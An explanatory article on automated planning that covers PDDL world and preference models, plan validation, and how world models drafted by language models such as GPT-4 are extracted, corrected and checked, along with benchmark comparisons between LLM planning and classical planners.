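# World models and preference models extracted from language models for planning, and how they are checked before use

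## Planning with a model of the world

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. Someone describes the current situation, the goal and the available actions, and a program called a planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. Typical applications are delivery fleets, spacecraft operations and household robots. The planner works only from the description. The part that covers actions is the *world model*, which specifies which actions are possible in each state and what state each one leads to. Planning researchers also call it a domain model or transition model. A *preference model* describes which outcomes or ways of acting a user prefers, in a form that lets a planner rank plans.

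For most of the field's history, specialists wrote these descriptions by hand. In recent years, researchers have also had them written by large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A world model or preference model that comes from a language model is an *extracted model*. To judge one, it helps to know what a correct model looks like, and a small kitchen is a simple enough example to show one in full.

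### States, actions and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver that searched through "world models", meaning sets of logical statements about a single situation, such as where the robot and the boxes are. Planning researchers now call such a description a *state*, and "world model" now covers the actions that turn one state into another.

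The simplest standard setting is classical planning. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines a classical planning task as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. The domain contains predicates and actions. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as "x is on y", and applying it to particular objects gives a fact that is either true or false. A state specifies whether each such fact is true. By convention, it lists only the true facts, and any fact not listed is false.

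Each action has three parts. Its preconditions, pre(a), are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. Its add effects, add(a), are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects, del(a), are the facts it makes false. In the basic case, where preconditions are a plain list of facts that must be true, two lines of set notation say everything about how an action works:

- action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s;
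- the state that follows is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The order in the second line matters when a fact is on both the delete list and the add list. The formal definition of these rules in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) removes the deleted facts before putting in the added ones, so a fact on both lists ends up true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state left by the one before it, and the last state contains the goal.

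Facts on neither list stay as they were. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for every relation an action left alone, such as one stating that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and had to prove after each step that those relations still held. Nilsson and Fikes chose to name only the relations that change and let everything else persist. This saves a great deal of work, but if a modeller forgets to list an effect, the model treats the affected fact as unchanged.

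Classical planning assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that the planner knows the complete initial state, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. Richer formalisms relax each of these assumptions, but the kitchen example below doesn't need them.

### A kitchen in PDDL

The standard notation for such tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), limits the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects, and excludes advice on how to search for a plan. A PDDL model has two parts, a domain that applies to every task in the same setting and a problem that gives the objects, initial state and goal of one task.

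The kitchen has a robot with a single arm, a counter, a microwave, and a plate with a cup stacked on it. The user wants the plate warmed. The microwave's door opens and closes by itself, so the model leaves it out. Five predicates are enough:

- (on ?x ?y): item x rests directly on or in y;
- (clear ?x): no item is stacked on x (the counter and the microwave have room to spare and count as clear throughout);
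- (holding ?x): the robot has x in its gripper;
- (hand-empty): the gripper holds nothing;
- (heated ?x): x is hot.

Here is the action of picking something up. A question mark signals a variable, and the word after a dash gives its type.

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x - item ?y - object)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
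                     (not (hand-empty)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

Read aloud: to pick up an item x from y, the robot's hand must be empty, x must be on y, and nothing may be stacked on x. Afterwards the robot holds x and y is clear; the hand is no longer empty and x is no longer on y. The two effects that begin with "not" are the delete effects, since PDDL has no separate delete list. The other two actions are shorter:

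```
(:action put-down
  :parameters   (?x - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?p) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?x))))

(:action heat
  :parameters   (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (on ?x microwave) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (heated ?x))
```

The robot can put down what it is holding on the counter or in the microwave. It can heat an item that is in the microwave if its hand is free to press the button.

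The "on" facts already determine whether the plate is clear, but the modeller still needs a separate "clear" predicate in the basic subset of PDDL, which is named after STRIPS. This subset cannot express "there is no item on x" as a precondition, so the modeller has to update "clear" by hand in every action that affects it. Richer versions of the language can express such conditions, but according to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it. Nothing in the program links "clear" to "on", or either word to its English meaning, so renaming "clear" to "p7" throughout would not change any plan.

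The problem completes the task:

```
(:init (on plate counter) (on cup plate) (clear cup)
       (clear counter) (clear microwave) (hand-empty))
(:goal (heated plate))
```

The initial state does not include (clear plate), so that fact is false and the robot cannot start by lifting the plate. A plan of five actions reaches the goal. The table leaves out (clear cup), (clear counter) and (clear microwave), which are true throughout.

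| Step | Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | plate on counter, cup on plate, hand empty |
| 1 | pick up cup from plate | hand empty, cup on plate, cup clear | holding cup, plate on counter, plate clear |
| 2 | put cup down on counter | holding cup | cup on counter, plate on counter, plate clear, hand empty |
| 3 | pick up plate from counter | hand empty, plate on counter, plate clear | holding plate, cup on counter, plate clear |
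| 4 | put plate down in microwave | holding plate | plate in microwave, cup on counter, plate clear, hand empty |
| 5 | heat plate | plate in microwave, hand empty | the same, and plate heated |

### Planners, validators and their guarantees

A planner finds such a sequence by search. STRIPS compared the current state with the goal, chose an operator relevant to the difference, and made that operator's unmet preconditions its next goals. In the kitchen, the difference is that the plate is not hot. Only "heat" changes that, and it requires the plate to be in the microwave. To put the plate there, the robot has to be holding it, and the plate must be clear before the robot can pick it up, so the robot has to move the cup first. Many later planners instead search forward from the initial state and use an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to decide which branch to try first.

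The kitchen example is small enough for a planner to list every state. Its 17 possible facts allow 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of true and false, but the three actions can reach only 33 states, counting the initial one. Adding a few dozen objects would make listing every state infeasible, and most research on planners aims to avoid having to do so.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A plan validator takes a domain, a problem and a proposed plan, and steps through the plan as in the table, testing preconditions and applying effects. The best-known validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced in the third International Planning Competition. They count a plan as valid if every step is executable and the final state satisfies the goal. If a plan starts by lifting the plate, a validator stops at step 1 because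 (clear plate) is false. VAL can also suggest repairs, a feature its developers wanted for space operations, where people wrote the plans and used the tool to find flaws.

A planner is *sound*, or in full *sound relative to the model*, if every plan it returns is valid according to the model it received. Its plans are correct if the model is correct, but they are not guaranteed to work in the world. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator that a planner applies to a description from the routine that makes a robot's motors turn. If the microwave's door jams, the robot cannot put the plate inside, but the five-step plan is still valid and VAL would still accept it, because the model contains no door.

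The software that checks a plan against the model can also be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich found incorrect plans that VAL accepted and correct plans that made it crash. They attribute part of the problem to code optimized for speed, which obscures the rules it is supposed to implement. By their rough count, the definition of a valid plan takes 224 lines in VAL and 50 in their own logical specification. They then built a validator that was competitive with VAL in speed, and used a theorem prover to prove that it conforms to their specification. This is about as well as anyone knows how to ensure that a checking program follows the rules of PDDL, but it doesn't show that the PDDL model matches the kitchen. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, in which people check the models that a language model writes, has a similar limitation, since a person may certify a wrong model as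 correct, which will lead to undesirable plans.

### Goals, constraints and preferences

What the user wants can enter a planning task in three ways.

A *goal* is a condition on the final state. In the kitchen example, the goal is (heated plate), and any plan that ends with a hot plate satisfies it.

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. Suppose the cup has a metal rim and must never go into the microwave. The goal alone does not ensure this. Exactly two five-step plans are valid for the task, the one in the table and another in which the robot puts the cup in the microwave at step 2 and then places the plate beside it. A planner may return either. To rule out the second, the modeller can give "put-down" another precondition, (allowed ?x ?p), and include in the initial state an "allowed" fact for every pairing of item and place except cup and microwave.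 Constraints on the order of events take more work. For example, a classical planner can follow Guan and colleagues' instruction to bring a fork first and then a plate only if someone adds facts to the state to record what has already happened.

A *preference* ranks acceptable plans without forbidding any. The user would rather find the plate on the counter than fetch it from the microwave. The five-step plan leaves it in the microwave, and two more actions would bring it back to the counter. Costs are a common way to express this preference. If each action costs 1 and leaving the plate in the microwave costs w, the short plan costs 5 + w and the long one costs 7, so the planner should choose the long one whenever w is greater than 2. If the robot cannot bring the plate back, the short plan is still available, whereas a hard constraint requiring the plate to be on the counter would have left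 no plan.

Later versions of PDDL have notation for preferences and for constraints on the whole course of a plan, but the notation doesn't determine which preferences and constraints to write. A validator can confirm that the long plan has a cost of 7, but it can't confirm that w is above 2, because that depends on the user, who may not have a number in mind. Howey and colleagues encountered a harder form of this problem in practice, where human planners pursue aims that are ambiguous, political, changeable or even secret, and that no planning language can express.

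### Who writes the model

The three kitchen actions contain 19 parameters, preconditions and effects. Guan and colleagues' corrected model for a household robot, also one-armed, had 22 actions with 271 parameters and conditions. Any of these can be wrong, and whoever writes them has to know both PDDL and the robot. Someone who knows that the gripper cannot open a drawer while it holds a mug often cannot write that as a precondition. *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey by Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), calls this dependence on specialised expertise a major bottleneck of automated planning. Before language models arrived, researchers had tried to reduce it with programs that learn action descriptions from example plans and with graphical editors for writing them.

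A pretrained language model looks promising as a source of action descriptions for two reasons. Its training text contains many remarks about what people do with plates, cups and microwaves, so the model may be able to supply preconditions that nobody has spelled out. The same text almost certainly includes PDDL, as Tantakoun and colleagues point out, and PDDL's plain, regular syntax suits a system that is good at turning descriptions into code. An engineer could then write one sentence saying that the robot can use a microwave to heat food, and receive a draft of the whole action. Guan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, because they considered language models a better source of such knowledge than of finished plans.

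## Why extract a model instead of asking for a plan

An engineer could skip the world model and ask the language model for a plan directly. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and one of Guan's co-authors, began testing this in 2022 and found that it mostly failed. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for using language models as sources of knowledge instead. Part of that case is now weaker, because the best language models plan far better than those of 2024.

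### The argument of 2024

The argument for extracting a model starts from what language models do well, which *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls approximate retrieval. A language model reconstructs a likely answer word by word rather than returning an exact stored record, as a database does. It can therefore supply something about almost any activity, from changing a tyre to loading a lorry, but there is no guarantee that a given detail is right. This may be good enough for a draft of a world model, because people and validators can correct it before anyone relies on it.

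Kambhampati and colleagues argue that plans are harder because a planner must not only know the actions but also fit them together, so that no step undoes the conditions a later step needs. Many texts connect plates with microwaves, but few mention that a one-armed robot must put the cup down before it lifts the plate, and must free its hand again to press the button. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that many people who report planning ability in language models have mistaken general knowledge for executable plans. For example, a wedding plan from a language model looks convincing partly because nobody intends to execute it line by line.

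Much of their evidence came from Blocksworld, a classic test domain in which a robot hand restacks blocks on a table. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The group then created Mystery Blocksworld by giving the actions and objects misleading names. This makes no difference to a classical planner, just as renaming "clear" to "p7" makes none in the kitchen example. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 renamed problems, and Claude 3 Opus, which had solved 356 of the originals, solved none. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the language models were probably recalling plans for similar problems rather than searching for new ones. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on each word, however hard the question, is unlikely to be carrying out a search whose length depends on the question. Having the language model check its own plans didn't help.

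A sound planner does this search reliably, given a correct model. Correcting a world model also takes less of people's time than correcting plans, because they do it once per domain rather than for every task. Guan and colleagues observed that language models tend to repeat a mistake in slightly different situations, so users have to keep giving the same correction. They add that checking a world model should be no more demanding than checking a plan, which already requires keeping the preconditions and effects of its actions in mind. Kambhampati warns that when people correct plans by hand, someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting until it appears may be steering the guesses, much as the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, unknowingly signalled when to stop tapping.

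### The LLM-Modulo loop

A corrected world model can serve a planner or a validator. Kambhampati and colleagues built their framework, LLM-Modulo, around validation. The language model proposes a plan and a set of critics check it. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, the language model can also convert it. A critic may simply reject the plan, point out one error, list all the errors or suggest a repair. A controller program collects the critics' responses into a new prompt, and the language model tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or after a set number of rounds.

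*Hard critics* test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its step and whether the plan stays within its budget. For a PDDL task, VAL can run these tests using an extracted and corrected world model; in other settings, a simulator can. *Soft critics* assess matters of style, such as whether a plan suits the user's preferences or would make sense to someone watching. In the kitchen, a soft critic might mark down a plan that leaves the hot plate in the microwave. A language model may serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because its judgments aren't guaranteed to be correct. A plan must pass at least the hard critics, so the framework's plans are only as reliable as those critics. The loop may also miss a plan that exists if the language model never proposes it.

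There is little reason to let an unreliable planner guess when a reliable one is available. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner, on any problem it can handle, can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop, in which a language model drafts plans and critics check them. They intend the loop for problems that don't fit a planner's input language. Their example is mission planning at NASA, where each critic, human or automatic, can at best confirm that it has no objection to a draft.

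When a language model proposed plans and the validator VAL critiqued them in a loop, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% in Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. A validator can reject bad plans, but it can't help much if the language model hardly ever proposes a good one.

The other application was travel planning. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used 180 requests from a public benchmark, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. They turned the benchmark's own rules into critics that checked format, hard constraints such as the budget, and common-sense constraints such as variety in restaurants. Within ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to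 5%. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports increases of about 16% and 21% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark.

Even with the critics, roughly four in five requests to GPT-4 Turbo ended without an acceptable itinerary. The critics also enforced the same rules that determined the score, an advantage a real travel agent lacks. The results were more promising for extraction, because GPT-4 Turbo could write most of the critics itself, and its code typically needed only minor fixes.

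### Three ways to plan with GPT-4

In May 2023, Guan and colleagues compared planning with an extracted world model to asking GPT-4 for a plan, using 27 tasks for their household robot and 21 in Logistics. GPT-4 drafted the world models and people corrected them. When GPT-4 was the planner, it received the actions in plain English, translated from the PDDL.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
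| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL, at most 8 times per task | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner, on the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

The planner Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's request into a PDDL goal. When GPT-4 wrote plans itself and revised them using feedback from the validator VAL, it often got stuck repeating the same faulty plan, and sometimes it introduced a new error while repairing an old one.

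The comparison favors the planner because it starts after people have corrected the extracted model and assumes a perfectly accurate initial state. The percentages also leave out some things that GPT-4 did better. Its plans followed instructions about order that the existing predicates couldn't express, even when the plans failed for other reasons. GPT-4 also rarely included actions that were physically possible but odd, such as putting an unused knife on the toaster, which Fast Downward occasionally did.

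### How well language models plan now

The claim that language models can't do the search has weakened the most since then. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Kambhampati's group tested it on their own benchmark. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. The theoretical objection is weaker too, because a reasoning model takes longer over harder problems. Yet o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems unsolvable, it recognised 27 of them and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

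Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their current results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the domain and problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and only plans that passed VAL counted. They compared the models with three classical planners, including two winners of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

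The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45. Scorpion Maidu was the strongest classical planner overall. The next column shows the best result of the three for each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Best classical planner per domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
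| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 253 | 245 | 231 |

A lead of 11 tasks is small, especially with only one attempt per task, and it disappears if the user can pick the right classical planner for each domain. Gemini did best where plans repeat a pattern, as in Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), and did badly in Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles). Still, GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that language models cannot assemble long plans.

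These models still do better with meaningful names. With random names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Some of Gemini's remaining success could come from memory, because in its reasoning traces it regularly identified four of the domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it solved 7 fewer tasks in those four domains and also 7 fewer in the four it never identified in its traces. If memory explained most of its success with random names, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

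Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan works, and they consider classical planners still well ahead at *optimal planning*, which requires the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a counterexample from one family of tasks, built on a graph with separate arms. On these tasks, Gemini 3 Pro outperformed both LAMA, a standard classical planner, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans, and it maintained its performance when names were obfuscated.

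Results for smaller models are weaker. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes, but made little difference to answers about which facts are reachable or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none in two domains it had not seen.

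Neither result holds for the largest models. But success on PDDL tasks evidently doesn't extend to every kind of planning. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model Corrêa and colleagues tested, averages only 49.8% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles about things such as knots and enclosure. On the easy level it scores 81.9%, against 99.9% for people.

In the Corrêa experiment, every language model received a correct, explicit world model in its prompt. This is the experiment's most important detail for choosing between extracting a model and asking for a plan. The results show that a language model can now replace the planner, but they don't show how well it would plan from a loose description of a kitchen.

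### Direct plans against PDDL pipelines

A more relevant comparison gives both methods the problem in ordinary language. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model answering directly with a pipeline in which the same model writes and repairs the PDDL domain and problem without human help, and a classical planner then finds the plan. On four sets of planning problems, the pipeline raised GPT-5.4's average success rate from about 28% to 97.5%. With Gemini 3 Flash, both methods averaged about 98%.

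The gain for GPT-5.4 looks suspiciously large. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on the same problems without any pipeline, so GPT-5.4's 28% may have more to do with settings, such as how long it reasoned, than with what it can do. On calendar, meeting and trip scheduling, the pipeline gave neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3 Flash a clear advantage. On hard Sokoban puzzles, it raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A language model that already plans well gains little from the planner and can do much worse if it writes the PDDL badly.

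These scores are also noisy, because a language model judged the plans. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rates for direct answers varied by 6.8 points on average. A more basic limit of such comparisons is that a higher success rate doesn't measure how good the PDDL is, because only one method has a planner to do the search. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own results.

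The pipeline does much better in some other settings. *EvoPlan* (2026) gives figures for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where the agent must explore to find the objects it needs. ReAct, which has the language model alternate between reasoning and acting, succeeded on 34% of tasks and used 4.2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A method based on PDDL succeeded on 94% with about a tenth of the tokens. In a separate test with renamed vocabularies, language models that planned directly scored 0%.

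One weakness of the pipeline has lasted since 2023. A planner needs a formal goal, so a person or program has to translate the user's words into one, and the translation can be wrong. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on requests from video game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Even with the best model, a perfect planner would plan for the wrong goal in about one request in 25.

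### What still favours an explicit model

The best remaining reasons for extracting an explicit model would hold even if language models were good at search. People can inspect the model before any plan exists and notice, for example, that "pick-up" is missing a precondition. A finished plan doesn't state the general assumptions behind it. Separating interpreting a request from solving the resulting problem also makes errors easier to trace. It allowed Guan and colleagues to attribute all of Fast Downward's failures to goal translation. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) gives this separation as a reason for the growing interest in the approach.

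Extraction can also cost less if the model will be used often enough. Suppose writing and correcting a world model costs M, a plan from a language model costs d, and a plan from a classical planner costs p. If both methods are equally reliable and d is greater than p, extraction is cheaper once the number of plans exceeds M / (d − p). In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Fast Downward averaged 0.12 seconds per Blocksworld problem and o1-preview averaged 40 seconds. The classical planners in the Corrêa experiment ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A delivery fleet that replans all day will recover M quickly, but asking for the plan directly makes more sense for someone planning one dinner party, who will probably never recover it.

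Validating a plan requires an explicit model, regardless of who or what wrote the plan. Validation takes little computation, and it matters most where a wrong plan does damage. A world model can also be used to show that a problem has no solution. If a planner searches every reachable state without finding the goal, then no plan exists according to the model. The language model o1-preview was poor at recognizing such unsolvable problems.

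There is also a good case for direct planning. Corrêa and colleagues consider the question of whether language models can plan nearly settled, and would rather ask what to build with them. A formal model can also lose information that the language model would have used, as GPT-4's better handling of order and habit suggests, and the Sokoban results show how much harm a bad formalization can do. Where mistakes are harmless and easy to undo, a guarantee that holds only within the formal model may not be worth that loss. Corrêa and colleagues still see promise in combining the flexibility of language models with the guarantees of classical planners.

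On the other side, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that reasoning models are much better generators but still fallible, and that they belong in the same loop with an external verifier. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) likewise calls the planning abilities of language models contested and treats the LLM-Modulo view as current. This position fits the new results better than the title "LLMs Can't Plan" does. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and VAL was needed to identify which ones. VAL could do so because those tasks came with a correct PDDL domain. A new kitchen doesn't come with one, so somebody has to write it, and a language model is the easiest source of a first draft.

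## Action models written in a planning language

Guan and colleagues worked out a procedure for getting that first draft from GPT-4 in 2023, and later methods still build on it.

### One action at a time

The prompt that Guan and colleagues used had five parts:

1. instructions for writing preconditions and effects in PDDL;
2. two worked examples from Blocksworld, so that users don't have to write any of their own;
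3. a description of the domain, including the types of object and physical limits such as the robot's single gripper;
4. a description of one action, with any conditions the engineer already knows about;
5. the predicates defined so far, each with its meaning in plain English.

For each action, GPT-4 gave the parameters, preconditions and effects, plus any new predicates it needed, with their meanings in English. The predicate list starts empty, so every predicate comes from the language model. A program adds the new ones to the list before it sends the next action. Without the list, the language model might write "holding" in one action and "in-gripper" in another, and a planner would treat them as unrelated facts. The English meanings help the language model reuse existing predicates where they fit, and they let users who don't know PDDL read the result.

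To see this in the kitchen, suppose the engineer adds a fourth action that stacks one item on another. A first run might go like this:

| Action described | Predicates already on the list | Predicates the language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | none | on, holding, hand-empty |
| put down | on, holding, hand-empty | none |
| heat | on, holding, hand-empty | heated |
| stack | on, holding, hand-empty, heated | clear |

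When the language model writes "pick-up", the list of predicates contains nothing about stacking, so the model may well forget that an item must have nothing on top of it. The predicate for this, "clear", appears only with the last action. Guan and colleagues therefore ran the whole process twice and started the second run with the complete list, so that "pick-up" can include (clear ?x). In their own example, the language model may not consider that a cupboard could be shut until the "open" action introduces a predicate for it.

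Describing all the actions in a single prompt might help the language model account for how they fit together. Guan and colleagues decided against it because the prompt could become too long for the models of 2023, especially once corrections were added, and because their results were already satisfactory.

### The errors in GPT-4's drafts

They tested the procedure on their household robot and on two domains from planning competitions, Logistics and Tyreworld, where an agent changes wheels on a car.

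| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions in the corrected model | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | more than 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | more than 94 |
| Total | 41 | 433 | 59 | more than 350 |

Graduate students who knew PDDL corrected each draft by hand and counted every correction as one error, whether they added a missing precondition, removed an irrelevant one, replaced a predicate or supplied a parameter. The total therefore roughly measures how far each draft was from a version the students accepted. It gives a redundant condition the same weight as a missing one that ruins the action.

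Three of GPT-4's 59 errors were in syntax and 56 were factual. The table undercounts syntax errors because it leaves out the simplest ones, which scripts had already caught and sent back to GPT-4. The most common of these was listing an existing predicate as new.

GPT-4 needed about one correction for every five parameters and conditions in the household domain, but only one for every 27 in Logistics and Tyreworld. Memorization may explain part of the difference, since Logistics and Tyreworld are old public domains. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of existing PDDL files and measured how much of the rest it reproduced. The overlap was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies, including Guan and colleagues', and 0.04 for the *Text2World* collection. The household result is therefore probably a better estimate of how many corrections an action model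 for a new kitchen would need.

Guan and colleagues single out two kinds of factual error. In one, GPT-4 overlooked objects stacked on top of others. The engineer specified in the notes for "pick up" that the item must not be on top of something else, and GPT-4 included that condition. But GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing may be on top of the item, which wasn't in the notes, even though the list already had a predicate for it from the "stack" action. In the kitchen example, the equivalent error is omitting (clear ?x) from "pick-up" on the second run as well as the first.

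The other kind, contradictory effects, was rare. For mashing food in a blender, GPT-4 wrote both that the food is in the blender afterwards and that it isn't. This contradiction is harmless under the usual rule that deletions come before additions, because the food ends up in the blender, as the engineer intended.

Before correction, some of GPT-4's drafts also failed to require the right kind of object. Its microwave action had a parameter with the comment "the microwave to use", but no condition requiring that object to be a microwave. A planner ignores comments, so the draft would allow the robot to heat food in any closed cupboard. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the pan, the stove burner, the cloth and the trash can. The prompt was part of the cause, because it offered only a few broad types such as "furniture or appliance".

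### Three tasks that look alike

The tasks that papers describe as generating PDDL from language differ considerably, so their success rates aren't comparable unless it is clear what the language model was given and what it had to write.

The least demanding task is to translate only the initial state and the goal. Someone has already written the domain, and the language model turns "the plate is on the counter with a cup on it, please warm it" into facts that use the existing predicates. LLM+P, a 2023 system by Bo Liu and colleagues, works this way. Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024) report in *NL2Plan* that a version of LLM+P without worked examples solved no tasks. In the goal-translation test by Balyo and colleagues, employees of their company wrote the 90 goals, most of them without having seen the domains, and half of the goals can't be expressed in PDDL at all. A translator therefore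 also has to recognize when a goal can't be expressed, rather than write the nearest goal that fits.

Writing the actions is harder. The language model receives the predicates and action names and has to work out each action's preconditions and effects. This is the task in the Text2World benchmark.

The hardest task is to invent the predicates too, because they determine what the actions can express. Most of GPT-4's predicates were concise and precise, as Guan and colleagues said, but "object-stacked" recorded that an item was on top of something without recording what it was on. This caused three of the 59 errors, one in "stack" and two in "unstack". GPT-4 also created one predicate for food heated in a microwave and another for food heated in a pan, so a request for hot soup becomes a goal that only one of the two appliances can satisfy. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of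 Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) found a similar weakness in GPT-4o. When they asked it to simplify existing PDDL domains, for example by merging "book hotel" and "book Airbnb" into "book accommodation", it handled the actions better than the facts those actions change.

Some methods give the language model part of the vocabulary. In *LODGE*, a system for robots by Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025), engineers provide a set of predicates, each with a program that tests in a simulator whether it is true. The language model can add more predicates. The table compares these methods with NL2Plan and PDDLCoder, a system from August 2026.

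| Method | Predicates | Actions | Initial state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | given | given | written by the language model |
| Text2World | given | names given, contents written | not part of the task |
| Guan and colleagues | invented | descriptions given, contents written | state given, goal written |
| LODGE | some given, some invented | invented and written | state given, goal written |
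| PDDLCoder | invented | names given, contents written | both written |
| NL2Plan | invented | invented and written | both written |

### Fixed steps or an agent

NL2Plan starts from a few sentences of ordinary English and follows six fixed steps. The language model lists the object types, arranges them in a hierarchy, describes the actions the task needs, turns each action into PDDL, and writes the initial state and goal. A classical planner then looks for a plan. The fourth step, turning actions into PDDL, is Guan and colleagues' procedure, including the second run. After each of the first five steps, a person or another copy of the language model can comment once on the result. A validator also checks the PDDL, but after eight error messages the pipeline accepts the draft even if it still has errors.

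In a small test, NL2Plan with GPT-4 solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 on its own solved 2. Gestrin and colleagues ran the whole pipeline only on the easiest task in each domain and reused the resulting model for the harder ones, adding by hand any extra types, predicates or actions those tasks needed. NL2Plan used about 100,000 tokens on average for a new domain, mostly to write the actions, compared with 630 for asking GPT-4 directly.

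*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) replaces NL2Plan's fixed sequence of steps with an agent, a language model that chooses which tool to use next. The agent can create and edit PDDL files, check their syntax, run a planner and ask for a review of the plan. It works for up to 50 rounds and can choose different repairs for a syntax error, a domain in which no plan exists or a plan that makes no sense.

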